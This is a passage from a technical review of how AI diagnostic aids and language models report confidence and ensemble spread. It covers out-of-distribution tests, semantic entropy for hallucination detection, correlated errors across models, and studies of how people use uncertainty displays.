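4. The networks sometimes disagree when they are wrong. An evaluator can take the aid's known high-confidence errors and see how many had low spread. If nearly all of them did, as in Inoue's top tenth, the spread adds nothing and the operator should go by the measured accuracy alone.
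5. The spread is low compared with its ceiling at that confidence, and repeated labels, where anyone can get them, support it.

The first three are enough for a decision about a typical patient, because a count of right and wrong answers already includes the errors all the networks share. The last two matter when the patient may belong to a group too small for its errors to noticeably change the count.

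## Tests of spread on unfamiliar inputs

To find out whether networks disagree when they are wrong, researchers train them on one kind of input and test them on another. Spread can flag unfamiliar inputs if it is higher on them than on familiar ones. For an operator to take "± 0.01" at face value, spread must also grow as much as the error does. Some methods meet only the first requirement.

Many of these tests report only the confidence of the averaged output, but this still gives some information about spread because, as explained earlier, high confidence forces low spread.

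### Letters, digits and damaged photographs

In the 2016 paper that introduced deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then tested them on pictures of letters. No digit was the right answer, so the networks should have given all ten digits nearly equal probabilities. The probabilities became more even as the ensemble grew, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave some letters a confidence near 1. The pattern was similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

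The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. This is the case an operator should worry about. The equivalent for the X-ray aid would be a disease that looks like pneumonia but was missing from the training films.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They damaged test pictures from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand), in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The right answers stayed the same, so they could still measure accuracy and calibration. Both got worse for every method as the damage increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy and, under heavy damage, the smallest calibration error.

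Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant fitted on held-back data, did well on undamaged pictures and much worse on badly damaged ones. The team also tested whether ensembles did better only because they contain more units. Under medium or heavy damage, networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

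They also repeated the digits-and-letters test, and most methods gave the letters high confidence. This is less favourable than the 2016 result but compatible with it. The 2016 paper showed that uncertainty on letters rises as networks are added, but the uncertainty can rise and still be too low to serve as a warning.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

ReLU networks tend to become more confident as an input moves away from the training data, and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that their confidence approaches certainty. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input.

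As an input $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. In that region the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so one class pulls ahead and its probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same slopes in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't prevent this, because the gaps still grow without limit.

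The theorem is about a single network. In an ensemble, each member becomes nearly certain, so the spread depends on whether they all favor the same class. For example, the scores for pneumonia in five networks might rise at different rates as a case moves away from the training data.

| Distance from the data | Five scores for "pneumonia" | Confidence and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.60 ± 0.03 |
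| 5 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| 20 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 0.996 ± 0.007 |

The scores keep moving apart, but the spread of the probabilities rises and then falls almost to zero. If the slowest-rising of the five scores fell at the same rate instead, the reading at distance 20 would be 0.80 ± 0.39, which would give the operator a clear warning. So an ensemble gives a warning far from its data only if at least one member moves towards a different answer.

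Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data and the theorem doesn't directly apply. Tables of laboratory values have no such limits, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply an entry by ten. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data.

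The theorem doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. For ordinary networks, they propose adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident answers to them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

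### Ensembles that were more confident on unfamiliar images

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, trained 30 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and grouped them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30. They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. At every ensemble size, average confidence was higher on these pictures than on ordinary test pictures from the known classes. An alarm based on low confidence would therefore have gone off more often on the familiar pictures than on the unfamiliar ones.

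The test is deliberately hard. ImageNet-O contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence, and the ensembles consisted entirely of ResNet-50s. The result shows that when one network is confidently wrong about a picture, 29 others of the same design tend to be confidently wrong too, as Inoue's pairs of networks were. It doesn't show how ensembles behave on unfamiliar pictures in general.

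The same team got a more reassuring result on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures of known classes selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Average confidence was only 34% to 42%. The models gave wrong answers with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the pictures, and the ensembles did so least often. Since accuracy was below 10%, at most about one error in 18 was made with that much confidence. For the remaining errors, confidence alone would have given an operator reason to be careful.

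Lu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference but have not tested it. A picture from a known class contains some features of the right answer, which compete with the misleading ones and keep confidence down. A picture from an unknown class may have no such competing features. If this is right, a high-confidence, low-spread reading is riskiest when the true diagnosis isn't among the aid's options.

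### Numerical predictions

When a model predicts a quantity, researchers can compare the spread with the size of the error. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, chose a student physics experiment because the right answer is known exactly. A pendulum of length $L$ and period $T$ gives the gravitational acceleration as $g = 4\pi^2 L/T^2$. They trained networks on 90,000 simulated pendulums with $g$ between 5 and 15 m/s² and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 m, then tested them outside those ranges. Each method gave ten predictions per case, and the spread was their standard deviation.

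When the true $g$ was above 15, the top of the training range, every method predicted a value near 15 and never above it. The error for a true value of 20 was therefore at least 5. The spread of the ensemble and of the Bayesian network rose, but far too slowly to cover such errors, because all ten predictions stayed near 15 and so shared the same error.

In an easier test, Caldeira and Nord moved the length out of range but kept $g$ between 5 and 15. They compared the stated intervals with the share of cases that fell inside them, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst possible).

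| Pendulum length | Ensemble | Bayesian network | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 m (familiar) | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.21 |

Of the three methods, dropout was the best on familiar pendulums and by far the worst on unfamiliar ones, so a comparison on familiar cases alone would have favored it. In this version, the network learned how many units to switch off. Because the task was easy and the data plentiful, it learned to switch off almost none. Its repeated passes were therefore nearly identical, and for most inputs the spread was zero, regardless of the pendulum's length.

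Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, ran such tests in industrial engineering. They trained surrogates, which are networks that imitate slow physical simulations, on 3,252 car shapes to predict air pressure and friction at each point of the surface. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The team then tested the surrogates on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (fairly similar in shape) and 100 estate cars (with a much more upright rear).

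They compared an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 20 passes, and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose uncertainty depends partly on how far an input lies from the training data. The last two columns of the table below give the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car has a higher average uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

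| Method | Rise in pressure error, estates | Rise in stated uncertainty, estates | Estates detected | Notchbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 35% | 11% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 18% | 3% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian process | 24% | 4% | 0.72 | 0.51 |

With every method, uncertainty rose by less than a third as much as the error. The ensemble's spread still detected estates fairly well, because even a small rise can be consistent enough to separate two groups. No method could detect the notchbacks, but errors on them were only about 4% to 5% larger than on fastbacks.

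The spread was too small even on familiar cars. Intervals meant to contain the true value at 95% of points contained it at 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout. Tangsali and colleagues used 100 held-back fastbacks to correct the ensemble, multiplying its spread by factors between 2.6 and 3.4. Coverage was then 95% on both new fastbacks and estates. The apparent conflict with the table arises because coverage averages over pressure and three friction values, and the friction errors grew much less than the pressure errors.

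In a harder second test, they trained surrogates on aircraft wing sections at angles to the airflow between about −2.5° and 12.5° and tested them up to 2.5° beyond either end. After correction on familiar angles, the typical ratio of error to stated uncertainty should have been 1, but outside the range it was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout's ratio was lower partly because its predictions were already poor inside the range and had less room to get worse. Although the Gaussian process badly understated its errors on unfamiliar cases, it was better at detecting them, with a score of 0.85 (0.91 if we count only its distance-based part) against 0.77 for dropout.

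Tangsali and colleagues also give a rough figure for how precisely spread can be measured with only a few networks. Under ideal conditions, the relative standard error of a standard deviation from $S$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$, or 35% for five networks. If an aid shows "± 0.010" on one film and "± 0.014" on another, the difference could easily be due to which five networks the manufacturer trained.

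### What an ensemble leaves out, and what happens as models grow

Jain and Bates measured how much of the epistemic uncertainty an ordinary ensemble captures. They define this uncertainty in frequentist terms, as how much the output would change if the whole procedure were repeated with new data and new random numbers. They imitated new data by giving random weights to the existing training cases. They retrained networks many times on four tasks and measured the effects of the data and the random numbers separately.

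The data effect ranged from 0.21 times the random-number effect on CIFAR-10 to 0.55 times on a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions. Ordinary ensembles reproduced 83% to 94% of the random-number effect and ranked cases in nearly the same order. Together, these figures suggest that an ensemble captures about 78% of the two effects combined on CIFAR-10 and about 54% on the skin lesions. The gap was largest on the small medical data set, as expected, because a different sample of that size could change the model considerably. These measurements use test cases similar to the training cases, so they don't measure the shared errors that dominate on unfamiliar ones.

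Spread between networks also seems to collapse as the networks get wider. Andreas Kirsch reported this in 2024 and suggested that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each large network acts as the average of $K$ independent small ones, the standard deviation between large networks is $1/\sqrt{K}$ of that between small ones, so with $K = 25$, a spread of 0.10 becomes 0.02. Kirsch found the same collapse when he deliberately built ensembles of ensembles, and he recovered some of the lost spread by splitting a large network into parts.

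Fellaji and Pennerath described a similar "hole" in Bayesian networks the same year. In their experiments, epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models and sometimes when training data was scarce, which is the opposite of what it should do.

A fall in spread is appropriate if the larger networks are more accurate, because there is less epistemic uncertainty to report. It is a fault when the networks converge on a wrong answer, because averaging removes the differences between the small networks but not their shared error. Confidence may behave better than spread. In the ImageNet-O test, larger single networks were less confident on the unfamiliar pictures and more confident on the familiar ones, although even the largest remained overconfident. Because spread falls as networks grow, an operator can't keep a threshold such as "check anything above 0.03" when the manufacturer replaces the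 aid's networks with larger ones.

### The dispute over evidential networks

Evidential networks output belief and uncertainty masses in a single pass, so they don't require training an ensemble. Bengs and colleagues objected on theoretical grounds that the training data don't determine the uncertainty such a network outputs. According to Jain and Bates, Jürgens and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing the uncertainty from evidential networks with the variation between models retrained on resampled data, which they regard as a correct reference. They concluded that evidential networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

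Supporters reply that the networks work in practice, since on standard benchmarks they often give higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. That difference is enough for an alarm. Jain and Bates point out more generally that detecting outliers often depends only on how the cases rank, not on the size of the uncertainty values, and the engineering tests support this. Dropout's spread on fastbacks was about four times too small, but it still tended to be larger where the error was larger (a rank correlation of 0.56).

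Maohao Shen and colleagues accepted part of this defence in 2024, arguing that evidential networks are best seen as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that when they succeed, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. The two sides therefore largely agree. A manufacturer can reasonably use $u$ to decide which films go to a specialist, after testing it on films that should trigger a referral. Printing $u$ beside the diagnosis as a measure of uncertainty is much harder to justify, because its size depends on a penalty weight the designer chose.

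### Calibrating the two uncertainties separately

The two-constant correction of Heiss and colleagues, introduced earlier, is called JUCAL. If $z_m$ is the score from network $m$ and $\bar z$ is the average score, the corrected score is

$$z_m' = \frac{\bar z + c_2\,(z_m - \bar z)}{c_1}$$

$c_1$ rescales all the scores, and $c_2$ rescales the distances between them. JUCAL tries many combinations of the two and keeps the one with the lowest average logarithmic penalty on the held-back cases.

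JUCAL works on scores, so it can recover disagreement that converting them to probabilities has hidden. At distance 20 in the earlier table, the scores were 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the reading was 0.996 ± 0.007. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the scores become 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the reading becomes 0.90 ± 0.20. The same constants have almost no effect on a familiar film whose five scores are all close to 8.

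Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on text classification in what they call a preliminary version of their work. JUCAL reduced the logarithmic penalty by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. It also let models list up to 20% fewer candidate answers while including the right one equally often. An ensemble of five with JUCAL could outperform an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling. Heiss and colleagues illustrate the benefit far from the training data with artificial problems, where the networks' scores do diverge.

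JUCAL can enlarge disagreement among the networks only where some already exists. If all five networks give an unfamiliar film a score of 8, the reading stays at 0.9997 ± 0 for every value of $c_2$. The engineering results suggest a further limit. For estate cars, the error rose by 24%, but the Gaussian process's total uncertainty and the distance-based part of it each rose by only about 4%. Since both parts of the uncertainty rose by about 4%, no reweighting of them can produce a rise of 24%.

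### Signals that catch what spread misses

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar input is to measure how far it lies from the training data. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Mahalanobis distance. A network converts each picture into a list of internal features before it computes any scores. The distance measures how far these features are from the average for the training pictures, and a deviation counts for more in directions where the training pictures varied little.

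They also built a combined detector from two measures of distance from the training data and two measures of how undecided the classification was. They set every detector to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar pictures. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures each detector caught for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "look-alikes" were pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble the ships, cars and birds in the training set.

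| Unfamiliar pictures | Network design | Low confidence | Distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ResNet-34 | 32% | 53% | 83% |
| House numbers | ResNet-50 | 45% | 34% | 89% |
| House numbers | DenseNet | 39% | 84% | 91% |
| Look-alikes | ResNet-34 | 38% | 38% | 51% |
| Look-alikes | ResNet-50 | 36% | 21% | 48% |
| Look-alikes | DenseNet | 34% | 20% | 32% |

Distance alone was erratic, catching 84% of the house numbers with one design and 34% with another, where low confidence did better. This is because the distance depends on the features a network has learned. Tangsali and colleagues warn that their Gaussian process has the same weakness, since it can't tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features. The combined detector did much better on house numbers, but it missed about half or more of the look-alikes. Kaur and colleagues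 set its weights using a small sample of the unfamiliar pictures, which a hospital wouldn't normally have, though they report similar results with artificially altered familiar pictures. They did not compare these signals with an ensemble's spread.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most alarms can be false. If 2% of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 83% of the unfamiliar ones gives about 17 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If 30% are unfamiliar, it gives 249 correct alarms and 35 false ones.

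Such a detector could make the reading accurate enough to use in the earlier example of a changing patient mix, where accuracy at high confidence and low spread fell to 88.6%, below the break-even point of 90%, once 30% of patients were unfamiliar. If the operator relies on the reading only when the detector does not flag the case, accuracy rises to 96.0% with a detector that catches 83% of unfamiliar cases and to 92.6% with one that catches 51%. These figures assume that the detector catches unfamiliar cases with a confident reading as often as it catches other unfamiliar cases, which is optimistic for any detector that partly relies on confidence.

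Checking accuracy within subgroups takes longer, but it can reveal errors that all the networks share, because it compares their answers with true diagnoses. Suppose the aid is right on 97% of its high-confidence, low-spread readings overall. An evaluator takes 100 such readings from each subgroup, such as films from portable machines, and raises an alarm if seven or more are wrong. For a subgroup with the normal accuracy of 97%, this produces a false alarm about 3% of the time. For a subgroup with a true accuracy of 85%, it produces an alarm more than 99% of the time, even if the five networks agree on every film.

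The evaluator has to know which groups to check and needs 100 labelled films from each, which may take years to collect for a rare kind of patient. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups that are all at 97%, there is a 47% chance of at least one false alarm, so the evaluator needs to test a second sample from any flagged group before concluding that the aid fails on it.

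## Tests of language models that repeat the same wrong answer

The models in the last section chose from a fixed list of classes or predicted a number. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write their answers as text and can word the same answer in many ways, so an aid built on one needs other methods to produce confidence and spread.

### How to get the pair from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often improbable tokens are drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

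Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers get low products even when they are right, so engineers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Both figures measure one exact wording, so if a model asked for the capital of France divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each wording scores lower even though the answer is the same.

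Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. A third, called P(True), is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True". Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so only the stated number is available for them.

To measure spread, the aid asks the same question several times and compares the meanings of the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at temperature 1. A second language model then checks pairs of answers. If each answer implies the other, they go in the same group. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the groups:

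$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. (The standard version weights answers by their token probabilities, but this simpler one performs about as well.)

Take a question from their paper, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose that all ten answers mean KRAS G12C, whatever their wording. There is one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. Now suppose that six answers mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The semantic entropy is

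$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30.

An entropy of 0 doesn't even guarantee that the model would give the same answer again. If a model gives an answer only 74% of the time, ten samples in a row will all have that answer about one time in twenty.

Repeated sampling uses the same network every time and varies only the random draws, whereas an ensemble or dropout varies the network. If the model gives KRAS G12C a probability of 0.96, about 96% of the samples will contain it. Agreement between samples is therefore largely another estimate of the model's confidence.

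### Random errors and learned errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model guesses evenly among four answers, ten samples have about a 1 in 262,000 chance of all matching. But if the training text often repeated a misconception, the model might give the wrong answer a probability of 0.98. Ten samples would then all give that answer 82% of the time, and when they did, the measured entropy would be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact.

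Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not guarantee factuality", because it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong after training on erroneous data.

They tested it on five sets of questions with LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old models. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. P(True) did so 70% of the time, and the entropy of exact wordings did so 69% of the time. They concluded that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors.

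The grouping step can also go wrong. When LLaMA 2 Chat answered a question about when a television service launched, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The second model put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answer was right.

Performance drops when the questions target misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, with five samples per question. The score was only 0.58. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the distributions overlapped too much for the difference to help much.

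Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that repeat from errors that vary. They counted an error as repeating if the answer at temperature 0 and 15 further samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. The table shows the range of scores for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B on two sets of trivia and science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
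|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on repeating errors almost by definition. These errors show no variation and right answers sometimes do, so the score can fall below 0.5. The second row is more worrying because it means that confidence taken from token probabilities also fails on many of the errors that spread misses.

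Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeating errors, or slightly more. So as these models grow, repeated sampling misses a larger share of their errors.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly at temperature 0 and in five further samples. They then put an irrelevant introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Simhi and colleagues counted how many of the resulting wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

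The share was between 10% and 40%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), and the measures included semantic entropy. Training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its wrong answers. With the child's introduction, about 20% of wrong answers had a probability above 0.5 in the original Mistral and above 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

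These percentages don't apply to all errors, since Simhi and colleagues excluded questions where the model had learned a wrong answer. The errors they studied should also be easier to catch. The model answered correctly when the question came without the introduction, so asking it in several wordings would have produced conflicting answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rewording questions as an extension of their method, but this wouldn't help with a misconception that the model repeats in every wording.

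### A test of both numbers in newer models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested token uncertainty and semantic spread together in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). They used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of tasks. Among the questions that models answered with made-up content, the share where all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to chance.

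Coarse grouping may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can count as the same. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, semantic entropy scored 0.49, but a measure that used the similarity values directly, without grouping, scored 0.75, so the samples did differ in ways that the grouping hid.

Token uncertainty caught some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. But among made-up answers with zero semantic entropy, 21% to 56% (depending on the task) had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges shows that between 8% and 55% of all made-up answers on a task would have zero semantic entropy and look more confident than a typical right answer. A classifier trained on both signals did best in nearly half of the comparisons. No method was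 best in all of them, so a company that uses one has to test it on its own questions.

### Calibration of stated confidence in 2026

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing reward guessing. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a random guess among four options still earns a quarter of a point on average. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored.

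ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a model that guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875.

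Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, so models of the same generation from the same company can differ a lot. These figures don't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

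When a model reports high confidence, its calibration at that level matters more than its average calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured both on a task of filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 0.13 and an error of 0.05 at the highest level. The other models were severely overconfident when their confidence was high.

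In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models. In one test, the models read values from pictures of charts and tables and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9 | 96.1% |
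| Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7 | 94.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same confidence, but Gemini made more than five times as many errors. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated much lower confidence. Like a threshold for spread, a rule such as "accept anything above 95" doesn't transfer from one model to another.

The averages can match even when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In a harder test, where the models searched a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83% of the time when the folder held only relevant files and 79% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The tests are small (34 chart questions in three versions and 41 document questions), and some conclusions depend on how answers were graded.

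Confidence can still help to rank answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open geometry conjectures and estimate its probability of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities ranked a solved conjecture above an unsolved one 71% of the time.

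### Whether a second model is better evidence

When small models estimate quantities, asking different models only partly avoids the learned errors that repeated samples from one model share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about as much as 1.65.

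The difference matters more for spread. If we put these correlations into the earlier formula for shared error, the typical error of the average is about three times the visible spread for thirty answers from one model, but only 1.2 times for answers from thirty different models. Disagreement between models is therefore a much better guide to how wrong their average might be than disagreement among one model's answers, provided their errors average out to zero.

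Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed existing results on multiple-choice questions for 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The models included Llama 3.1 and 3.2. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard (13% expected by chance). More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

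Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

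Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong, because the average model was right on only 74.6% of questions and several weak models' votes counted as much as those of the best. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5, so when they unanimously chose an answer, it was right at least 95% of the time. Most of the five failures involved doubtful questions, such as one that referred to a document the models hadn't received. The models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

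*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer for only 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. In a third, all four models had learned the same convention despite independent training, and gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

These low counts are compatible with the 60% and 87% figures, which cover only questions that models got wrong. Strong models get few questions wrong, and a unanimous error requires every model on the panel to make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B, so a second model can catch many errors that repeated sampling misses.

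Results from forecasting are less encouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions, and surprising events make all forecasters wrong together.

The operator needs to know how likely an answer is to be wrong when two models agree on it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives figures for estimating this for models that judge which of two texts is better. Leading models were right 89% of the time, and the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models (0.40). Because there are only two options, two wrong judges always agree. These figures imply that an agreed verdict is wrong about 6.0% of the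 time, compared with 11% for one judge and 1.5% for two judges with independent errors.

The errors of leading models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. But a less similar second judge isn't automatically better. Suppose the open-weight judge is right 75% of the time. When it and a leading model agreed, their verdict would be wrong about 5.2% of the time, only slightly less often than with two leading models. They would agree on just 71% of cases instead of 89%, and the operator would have to settle the rest.

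## Experiments in which people were shown confidence and spread

An operator who sees "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01" has to notice the 0.01, understand it and weigh it correctly in the decision. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reported limited knowledge of how people use aleatoric as opposed to epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have since run several experiments, but most did not show people confidence and spread together. Some displayed a range of prices, and others explained in words where the uncertainty came from.

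### How far "aleatoric" and "epistemic" match confidence and spread

Spread is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so showing people epistemic uncertainty is a reasonable substitute for showing them spread. Aleatoric uncertainty is a poorer substitute for confidence, because confidence falls when either kind of uncertainty rises.

Suppose seven of ten networks give a film a pneumonia probability of 0.99 and the other three give 0.01. Each probability is close to 0 or 1, so the aleatoric part of the variance is only 0.01. The probabilities differ widely between networks, so the epistemic part is 0.20. The aid would show "pneumonia, 0.70 ± 0.45". An operator told only that aleatoric uncertainty was low might expect a confidence much higher than 0.70.

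If both kinds of uncertainty are low, their total is low, so the output has high confidence and low spread, which is the combination that matters most.

An aid that predicts a price usually has no confidence score to display. The closest equivalent to showing confidence and spread is an interval, whose width normally combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

Experiments with labels also differ from showing people a measured spread. When an experimenter tells people that an AI has little experience with a case, they can take this as fact, but a measured spread of 0.01 can miss whatever error the networks share. Experiments with labels therefore test how people react to a stated lack of knowledge, but not whether they realise that a low spread can hide a lack of knowledge.

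### A probability with its range

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) describes the display closest to one that shows confidence and spread together. Online participants read a description of a person and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. The cases came from three public data sets, on census records, German credit applicants and students. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then learned whether they had been right. Everyone did 8 practice cases and then 40 more. The aid was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It was right on 88% of the census cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases.

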